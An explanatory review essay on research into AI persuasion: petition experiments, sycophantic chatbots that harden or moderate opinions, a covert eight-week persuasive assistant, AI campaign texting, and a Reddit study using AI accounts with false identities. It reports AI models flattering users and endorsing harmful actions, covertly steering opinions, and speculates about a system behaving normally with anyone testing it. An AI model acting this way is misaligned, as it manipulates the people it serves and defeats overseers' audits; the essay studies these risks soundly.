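Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI encourage 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling it to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies, including emotion, appeals to identity and escalating commitments, got the most signatures (23.7 points).

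Among the AI versions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, those that changed attitudes most were not noticeably better at getting signatures. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, how attitude change grows with computing may be a poor guide to how an AI's influence over behaviour will grow.

### Slower gains and the direction of change

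Diminishing returns would make AI less persuasive than some people fear, but they wouldn't make it reinforce existing opinions. In the British experiments, the shift in opinion was about 70% larger in the most persuasive conversations than in the average condition, both among all participants (15.9 points versus 9.4) and among those who initially disagreed (26.5 versus 15.2).

The balance could still change if returns diminished at different rates for opposition and agreement. In the earlier example, an AI moved people 12 points by opposing them and 4 by agreeing with them, so the two effects balanced when it opposed people in a quarter of its conversations. Doubling both effects would not change that share. If only the effect of agreement doubled, to 8 points, the AI would have to oppose people in 40% of its conversations to balance the effects. If the effect of opposition rose to 18 points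 and the effect of agreement stayed at 4, the share would fall to about 18%. The published scaling curves can't show which of these outcomes is most likely because they pool people who began on the AI's side with people who began against it.

In the petition experiments, the AI affected attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but affected signing mostly among those who did. The researchers concluded that the limits of the rating scale couldn't explain this difference. An AI that had stopped getting better at winning over opponents might therefore still improve at moving sympathizers to act on the opinions they already hold. But signing varied little between strategies, and the researchers think the main obstacle may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

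## AI that agrees with its users and strengthens what they think

An AI could harden people's opinions just by agreeing with them. Beth Barnes warned of this in 2021, predicting that training on customer feedback would make AI sycophantic. Klapper gave a similar account of the mass media in 1960, but his audiences had to find a source that agreed with them, whereas a chatbot can provide that agreement on demand. Experiments have since tested most steps in Barnes's argument.

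### How often AI agrees, and why

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

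An AI isn't always wrong to agree with a user. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test in which models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions in 58% of cases when users disputed them. But this figure includes cases where the user was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 14.7% of cases.

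For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote 60 messages in which a user described a decision, such as how much money to give a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model, on average, raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, though newer models were no more one-sided than those from 2024. Most of these decisions were economic, but *AI Pandering* documents chatbots adopting their users' framing of political questions too.

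Researchers have measured the agreement well, but none of these studies trained a model to test whether training on approval causes it, so that explanation is mostly an inference. It is plausible, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and a model will learn to agree if raters reward agreement. But Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes. For example, a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it, or may continue the conversation in a way that fits what the user has said.

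A developer can easily make a model more sycophantic, even by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had unintentionally made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", a phrase quoted in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026).

### What happens when researchers tell an AI to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then talked with GPT-4o. For the conversations about gun control, the researchers told the chatbot either to validate the participant's view or to question it, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots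 inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control conversation did, and made people 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions had no clear effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

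These shifts come from the same topic, model and scale, so we can compare them with each other, but not with the 13-point shifts on British policy proposals. Agreement and opposition shifted opinions by about the same amount. Based on these figures, an AI would have to question people's opinions in about 54% of its conversations to avoid making those opinions more extreme overall.

But the questioning chatbot was meant to open people up to other perspectives, so it may have moved them less than a chatbot trying to win them over would have. In the experiments on presidential candidates and party leaders, the AI did try to win people over, and opponents moved further than supporters. Measuring extremity can also miss changes of opinion. If extremity means distance from a midpoint of 50, someone who goes from 60 to 40 has changed sides without becoming any less extreme.

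The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to a validating one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a challenging one. This difference disappeared when the chatbots supplied no facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Agreement therefore seems to harden opinions in much the same way that AI changes them, by supplying one-sided information, but the user's opinion determines which side the AI argues for.

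Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving AI endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do. People who talked to it rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

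In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The effect on how right they felt was larger, and it did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether the researchers said a human had written it.

These experiments had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from approval strengthening people's opinions and how much from disapproval weakening them.

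### Certainty without progress

Batista and Griffiths explain how agreement can mislead someone who reasons well. Suppose a user wants to know which of two rules, A or B, produces some data, and thinks they are equally likely. The true rule is A, which produces a certain kind of example 80% of the time, while B produces it 20% of the time.

An honest AI shows the user an example from the true rule. There is an 80% chance that this raises the user's belief in A to 80%, and a 20% chance that it lowers it to 20%. On average, the user's belief in A rises to

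(0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 68%.

A sycophantic AI instead shows each user an example from the rule they guessed. Users will then be 68% sure of their guess on average, whether it was A or B. If half guessed each rule, the group has become polarized, but its average belief in the truth is still 50%. Further examples will push each user closer to certainty. The users' only mistake was to assume that the AI hadn't picked its examples to match their guess.

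To test this, Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

| How GPT-5.1 chose the sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
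|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When GPT-5.1 could choose sequences freely, the results were about the same as when it was instructed to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. The large loss of confidence among people who saw random sequences was mostly justified, since about 70% of them still had the wrong answer.

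This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary assistant can strengthen a mistaken belief. But people have little stake in a number puzzle, and the participants had held their guesses for only a minute or two. Batista and Griffiths don't know whether the same would happen with political opinions, which people hold more firmly.

### Ordinary assistants that narrow disagreements

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite effect with an ordinary chatbot. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that imitated a typical commercial assistant, for others they talked to a more sycophantic version, and for the rest they used no chatbot.

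About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without AI, and the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Both sides moved by similar amounts. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic AI would widen the gap.

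The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, did not detectably change the gap. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel out the conversation's moderating effect.

An agreeable chatbot can moderate people's choices partly because it still tells them things they hadn't considered. When a decision had a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. People may also expect flattery and discount it, so the chatbot's doubts influence them more than its praise. Consistent with this, the chatbot had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly than on others.

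The chatbot also made people more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, although their choices became less extreme. A researcher who measured only confidence might therefore have concluded that the AI had hardened their original opinions.

Few people see how they invest a small sum as part of their identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on topics that people do see that way. Frantzi and colleagues studied one such topic, feminism. They asked 616 people in Britain whether it had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead.

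GPT-4o moved people 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when instructed to hold that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when instructed to hold the opposite one. When given no position, it moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", and those who initially disagreed with that view moved the most.

An AI judge, whose ratings the researchers checked against human ones, rated GPT-4o as sycophantic in 98% of the conversations where GPT-4o had no assigned position. GPT-4o praised people's insights and softened its objections. People enjoyed sycophantic conversations more and felt that the AI shared their views, but their opinions changed no more or less than other people's. This comparison is weak, because nearly all the conversations were sycophantic and the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random. The shift toward feminism is better evidence that an AI can flatter people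 and still draw them away from what they think, because the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to GPT-4o.

Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a similar argument by the Financial Times's data editor that AI tends to draw users toward mainstream and expert opinion. If so, an ordinary assistant would reinforce users' opinions when they are mainstream and weaken them when they aren't.

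### Small agreements that add up to a new belief

The most alarming evidence about sycophancy comes from individual cases. Batista and Griffiths cite press reports of users whom chatbots may have led into delusions. These conversations can last for hours or days, and users often come away feeling they have made a big discovery. Cheng and colleagues cite cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide.

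Such cases are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they can't show how common it is or how much of the harm the AI caused. Someone who is becoming ill may spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, so even a one-in-a-million event would happen to a thousand people.

These cases may not be reinforcement at all. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes how a delusion might grow. A user suspects a secret pattern in stock market data, and the AI encourages the idea. The user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the AI also encourages. The table gives invented numbers, out of 100, for how strongly such a user might believe three successive claims.

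| Claim | Belief before the first conversation | Belief just before the AI agrees | Belief after the AI agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| These prices may follow a pattern | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| The pattern can predict crashes | 10 | 55 | 70 |
| I am the only person who can see the next crash coming | 1 | 55 | 70 |

Whether we call this reinforcement depends on when we first measure the user's opinion. The AI only ever agrees with something the user already thinks is more likely than not, so every change from one minute to the next is reinforcement. But measured from the start, the user has come to believe a claim that would have seemed absurd to them then, which is a larger change of opinion than almost any experiment has produced.

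An AI that agreed with everything would have no control over where this process led, but a more capable system with a goal of its own might be able to steer it. If a user suggested ten ideas, the system could be enthusiastic about the two that served its goal and less enthusiastic about the others. The user would experience this as support for their own thinking, and would have little reason to resist it as they might resist an open argument. This remains speculation, because none of the experiments on sycophancy gave an AI such a goal.

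Short experiments may also miss agreement that builds up over time. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* says that chatbots can become more likely to mirror their users' views during long conversations in which they store details about the user.

### Getting people to act on what they already think

An AI can also make an opinion matter more, without making it more extreme, by getting people to act on it. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation of about seven minutes increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The petitions covered subjects such as animal welfare and voting reform. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign.

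Most of the additional signatures seem to have come from people who already agreed, meaning they had rated their support above 5 out of 7 before the conversation. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs replicating.

The AI's tactics fit this pattern. It did well when it helped people plan when and how they would sign (21.2 points), or led them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6 points). These tactics help people do what they already half intend to do. Even if a supporter's rating of the cause doesn't change, the campaign gains a signature and a name on its mailing list.

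Signing takes very little effort or sacrifice, and the experiments don't show whether AI could get the same people to join a strike or give up a weekend. They also don't show whether signing made people hold their opinions more firmly.

This kind of reinforcement also differs from sycophancy, because the researchers had instructed the AI to get signatures without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. An assistant that merely agreed with its users would have no reason to send them to a petition. A campaign that wanted signatures might direct a very persuasive AI mainly at people who already agreed with it, because supporters are easier to mobilise.

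### Why companies might favour agreement

Even if opposition moves people further than agreement, it may have less influence overall if people seldom hear it. Companies that sell assistants need customers to come back, and users seem to prefer agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that, among people who discussed a real quarrel, those who talked to the approving AI trusted it more and rated their willingness to use it again 13% higher. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people chose chatbots that agreed with them over chatbots that challenged them. They also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so they probably saw little reason to discount the agreement.

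*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes research on conversations that could lead users toward false beliefs or toward actions that conflict with their values. Users rated these conversations higher than ordinary ones. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings might unintentionally make it more harmful.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the demand for agreement has a limit. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The other experiments compared an agreeable AI with one that disapproved of people or challenged them, so these results don't contradict them. Users may already get about as much agreement as they want. That would help explain why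 models have not become more sycophantic since 2024, and would give companies little reason to make them confront people more.

Average preferences may matter less if users can choose how agreeable their assistant is. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, reports that some AI companies have begun to offer a choice of personalities, and that the right amount of sycophancy differs from person to person. A manager who wants blunt facts could choose an assistant that gives them, while someone who wants to hear that they are right could choose one that always agrees, even if most users would find that tiresome.

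## Whether people meet opposing arguments outside experiments

In most of the experiments, people heard a case against their opinion because researchers had paid them to. Outside experiments, they can use a chatbot only for other things, such as recipes, and delete a campaign's text message unread. Even an AI that is very good at changing minds will change few if people rarely hear it disagree with them.

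### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive assistant

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by steering its users less obviously.

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot built to resemble popular commercial ones. People who already used AI could transfer their settings and preferences. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the chatbot, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

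For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. (For those with no opinion, the side it argued was random.) The assistant was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally, as it might in a conversation about jobs or taxes. Everyone else had the same assistant without these instructions, and at the end 632 of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their opinion.

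The researchers chose basic income because they thought opinions on it would be easy to move. Few politicians talk about it, so few Americans have firm views, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. They expected nearly everyone with the secretly persuasive assistant to hear about it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to every group's home page, and by the end 60% had heard the assistant mention it. It had come up in about 3.4% of their conversations.

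| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift away from prior opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Shift among people who had opposed basic income (SD) | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Shift among people who had supported it (SD) | 0.022 | 0.42 |

In the hypothetical vote, anyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month counts as voting for it, and everyone else as voting against. The hints' effect on the main scale is barely distinguishable from zero, and their effect on the vote could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew as people saw more hints.

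Neither supporters nor opponents of basic income were consistently easier to persuade. The hints had more effect on opponents, perhaps because a case for basic income was easier to slip in than a case against it, but the open conversation had more effect on supporters. The strength of people's opinions also made little difference. The hints worked about equally well on people near the middle of the scale and near the ends. The open conversation may have worked slightly less well on people near the ends, but that result disappears when the analysis leaves out people who began neutral.

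### Why the hints did so little

Four in ten people never heard the assistant mention basic income, but this explains only part of the gap. Having the secretly persuasive assistant raised the share of people who heard it argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, their opinions moved by 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

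Some of the remaining gap is probably there because the effect of the hints faded. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people had heard their last hint weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening to argue within a day of the final survey, those who heard it argue moved by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. But these people differed from the others in how they used the assistant, so the comparison isn't randomized.

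The hints were also much weaker arguments. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation with the assistant, compared with 212 words in the open one. More hints didn't help, at least over the small range the experiment covered. The assistant argued its side 1.9 times on average with people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings, and 0.8 times with people whose conversations had offered the fewest. The first group's opinions moved no further than the second's.

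Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the assistant. It had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and an effect of about 0.10 remained three weeks later. An assistant with secret instructions can evidently change people's opinions when they spend a whole conversation on the subject, but getting them to do that is difficult.

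Even these restrained hints made people slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by a little over 0.1 standard deviations in each case. But they didn't trust it measurably less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so a company might not lose many customers.

The researchers think some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The issue was not partisan, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features made it harder. They didn't train the models to be persuasive, people had used the assistant for only a month, and everyone knew the study might expose them to persuasion. The effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

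The researchers estimate that users gave the assistant about 18 openings each to mention basic income during the eight weeks, but it did so in only 11% of those conversations. A bolder or more skilful system could have mentioned it in many more, though its users might then have been more likely to notice.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, its effects should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this. Yet Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

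But an election result is weak evidence about any single cause. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements, and the polls could have been wrong for many other reasons. The AI in the experiments also did well largely because it could answer people at length, which a video advertisement can't do. Ordinary political advertisements have tiny effects, so a campaign that used AI to make them more cheaply would have no reason to expect a large swing.

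Text messages are a better test because the AI can hold a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that give a chatbot approved material and let it talk to thousands of voters a day. Some campaigns use these chatbots to find out what voters care about, and others also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" but uses it because he wants voters to feel listened to.

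Few voters reply to campaign texts. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% did. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, a group used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in a Wisconsin court election, and just over 10,000 responded. An executive at another firm said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He said that 10% to 20% of the people who engage exchange ten or more texts.

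Suppose that everyone who replied to the Wisconsin texts had a full conversation, and that each conversation was as effective as the open one about basic income, which changed the votes of 21 people in a hundred. The AI would have gained about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the people it texted. The true number would almost certainly be lower, since many replies to campaign texts are short and hostile. No pollster could detect such a small change. So we should expect no visible swing even if AI is just as persuasive outside experiments as in them, because hardly anyone had a full conversation with it.

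Phone calls have not worked any better. In 2024, Democratic congressional candidate Matt Diemer used an AI to call voters. It introduced itself as "Ashley, an artificial intelligence volunteer." Few people answer automated calls, and The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) reports that most who answered this one hung up within seconds.

Simon expects this problem to last. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is harder. He cites cost estimates by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that support this view. They estimate that persuading a voter, including the expense of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign would welcome that saving, but most of its spending would still go toward getting voters' attention, which better arguments don't make much cheaper.

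Campaigns may also be slow to adopt a tool that works. One company that sells AI texting told NPR it had helped ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than a hundred in 2026, but by July it had reached only about half its target. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a progressive organising and fundraising company, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk that a chatbot will say something false or horrific in a candidate's voice. The midterms therefore showed how a minority of campaigns used an unfamiliar tool, and a future election could look different even if AI doesn't improve.

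### Influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns have fewer scruples than candidates do, but Tadepalli finds that they have also had little success with AI. OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five operations that had used ChatGPT. Many used it to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that run it.

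This is good evidence that unlimited text doesn't create an audience, but weaker evidence about persuasion, because these operations used much older models, mostly to write posts rather than to talk to people. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and a successful one might look like an ordinary change in public opinion.

Linch's low rating of current systems outside the laboratory is based more on impressions of what AI has visibly done than on experiments. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what AI could do, since ethical rules stop researchers from using the methods a malicious persuader would use, though one team ignored those rules.

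### People who had asked for a challenge

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum for people who want to hear objections to their views. A poster who changes their mind, even on one point, awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. For each post, the AI drafted 16 replies, another model picked the most promising, and an account that appeared to belong to a person posted it.

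*Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract about the project, reports results for 478 posts. AI replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. Replies tailored to the poster's age, politics and other characteristics, which an AI had guessed from their past comments, earned one 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human replies. The tailored replies also did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced human persuaders. Nobody publicly suspected that the accounts were AI.

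The comparison with humans could be biased because the researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but not to AI or human replies. They also left out more than half of the posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted, and the people who deleted them may have reacted differently.

The ethical problems were worse. Forum members had not agreed to take part, and the AI accounts used false identities, including, according to Linch, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They abandoned the work after a public backlash and never published a full, peer-reviewed report. Linch condemns the study but thinks the lying makes its results more relevant to malicious persuasion, since a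 malicious persuader would also lie.

Despite these weaknesses, the result suggests that AI persuasion can work outside a paid study. The forum's users had written out their opinion, asked for objections and set aside time to read them, while undecided voters in Wisconsin had done none of these things. Willingness to listen may therefore matter more than being in an experiment, but people this willing are a small and unusual group.

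### What people ask AI about

Most people rarely give an AI assistant the chance to challenge their political views. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. In that survey, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, compared with 68% who were likely to use news articles.

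If a chatbot had 500 million conversations a week and only 0.01% of them were requests for advice on how to vote, it would still get 50,000 such requests a week. People who ask a chatbot whom to vote for are probably undecided and ready to listen, even if people who raise politics are generally unusually engaged and hard to persuade, as Velez and colleagues expect.

People who use AI only for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets hear neither side of a political argument from it, so it neither changes nor reinforces their opinions. People's choice of assistant would reinforce their opinions only if they picked one that shares their politics. Participants in experiments have preferred chatbots that agree with them, but most people probably don't yet choose their everyday assistant this way. They are more likely to choose one because it is useful or came with their phone.

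People could meet fewer opposing arguments if AI becomes highly persuasive. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes argues that such AI would favour ideologies that are good at keeping their members and spreading. A movement that convinced its followers to use only an approved assistant would lose fewer of them to outside arguments, and over time such movements would grow at the expense of more open ones.

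An assistant that people use every day for other reasons could instead show them arguments they would never have looked for. In the eight-week experiment, six in ten people heard about basic income, though few of them had planned to discuss it. The hints also seemed to affect people more if they had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance. An assistant that has given someone good advice for five years might be able to say more than two sentences about politics without annoying them, but no experiment has come close to testing this.

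### Rival persuaders and dominant companies

Other persuaders will also compete for the same listeners. Political parties have already begun to study what chatbots say about them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research that found chatbots relayed the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. The researchers thought that parties could make chatbots relay their message better by repeating it consistently in campaign material and official records. If both parties do this, much of their effort will cancel out, at least among people whose chatbots draw on both parties' material.

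The effects of rival assistants cancel out only if the assistants have similar reach. Suppose two assistants can each win over 1% of the users who disagree with them. One favours the left and has 80 million such users, while the other favours the right and has 20 million. The first wins over 800,000 people and the second 200,000, so the left gains 600,000 more people than the right even though the assistants are equally persuasive.

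A company with most of the market could therefore have real influence. Velez and colleagues think this influence would be hard to use undetected, because outsiders could send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. Such checks would work best against an instruction that affects everyone in the same way. A system that tried to influence people only at selected moments, and behaved normally with anyone who seemed to be testing it, would be harder to catch.

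Rival systems might also fail to correct each other because, as a commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out, nobody may have placed the second AI where it could catch the first one's lies. A persuasive AI could also influence someone's allies and social media, not just the person directly. That person would then hear the same claim from several sources that seem independent, and people have a poor record of resisting what everyone around them believes.

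Small effects can also matter when a contest is close. Suppose 40% of voters use an assistant that favours one candidate, half of those users oppose that candidate, and the assistant wins over one in a hundred of these opponents. The candidate gains 0.2 points of the vote, and the lead changes by 0.4 points if the votes come directly from a single rival. In a very close race, but hardly any others, that would change who governs even though almost everyone's opinion stayed the same. The estimate is probably too high, because opinions about basic income are less firm than opinions about candidates.

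### Distrust of a biased source

People discount a source they think is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources from the party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

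People moved 1.20 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and 0.86 points, or 28% less, with it. The share who gave up the mistaken belief completely was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it. People who read the warning wrote more and argued harder. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, so distrust could make people hear opposing arguments less often as well as accept less of them.

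Even so, these suspicious and argumentative participants moved toward ChatGPT's position on average. Distrust weakened persuasion without causing backfire.

A warning can make AI less persuasive without mentioning political parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI then argued against their views on housing or another political topic. The warning cut the shift in opinion by about half, and also telling people which side the AI would take made no further difference. The warning did not detectably reduce people's general trust in AI.

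That is a large effect for a few sentences, but everyone read them just before the conversation. A notice that people see every day might soon have little effect. The warning could also lead people to keep mistaken beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a belief that most economists think is false. Orchinik and Rand accept that a good warning should make people more discerning, not just more sceptical of everything an AI tells them.

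Perceived bias could also shift the overall effect toward reinforcement, because people tend to suspect that a source is biased when it disagrees with them. In the earlier example, opposition moved people 12 points and agreement moved them 4, so the AI had to oppose people in at least a quarter of its conversations to avoid reinforcing their opinions overall. If perceived bias halved the effect of opposition, the AI would have to oppose them in at least 40%. Nobody has tested whether warnings also weaken the effect of agreement.

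Most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinions yet about ChatGPT's politics, but this may change. Donald Trump and Elon Musk have complained that AI is "woke", and some activists on the left want people to give up ChatGPT. If assistants come to seem as partisan as television channels, each will be less able to persuade the other side's voters.

A skilful persuader would avoid seeming biased. The AI accounts on Reddit avoided suspicion by posing as people. A trusted assistant wouldn't need to pose as anyone, and could earn a reputation for fairness by giving balanced answers on every subject except the one on which it was trying to persuade people. But it would have to persuade them gradually, because users noticed even the restrained hints about basic income.

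### A persuader that can also win attention

The evidence about unanswered texts and rare openings comes from systems that are bad at getting people to listen. Under Linch's broad definition of persuasion, a system that argued brilliantly but had no audience would not be superhuman. A superhuman system could presumably write an opening message that more than 1% of voters would answer, or become a companion people sought out. We can't tell from the failures of 2026 how hard this is.

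But if every campaign, company and cause had such a system, they would compete for the same limited free time, and most would still usually lose. Their messages might also become so common that people stopped answering strangers at all. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns use technology, told NPR that political texts used to work until campaigns overused them.

Winning people's attention may also conflict with changing their minds. Velez and colleagues took real opening messages from their users and generated a reply to each under the instructions for open persuasion. They used a model trained on human preferences to score these replies against ones that contained only hints. The openly persuasive replies scored lower, and the gap was largest when they brought up basic income. The scores predict what people like rather than measure it, but they are consistent with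 the experiment, in which people felt slightly less warmly toward an assistant that disagreed with them.

If that pattern holds for stronger systems, a persuader that needs people to come back has a reason to disagree with them gently and seldom. It could agree with someone for months before disagreeing once, and so might reinforce far more opinions than it tried to change. But people also pay tutors to correct them, and members of r/ChangeMyView seek out people who disagree with them. A system with superhuman social skill might make disagreement enjoyable for many more people.
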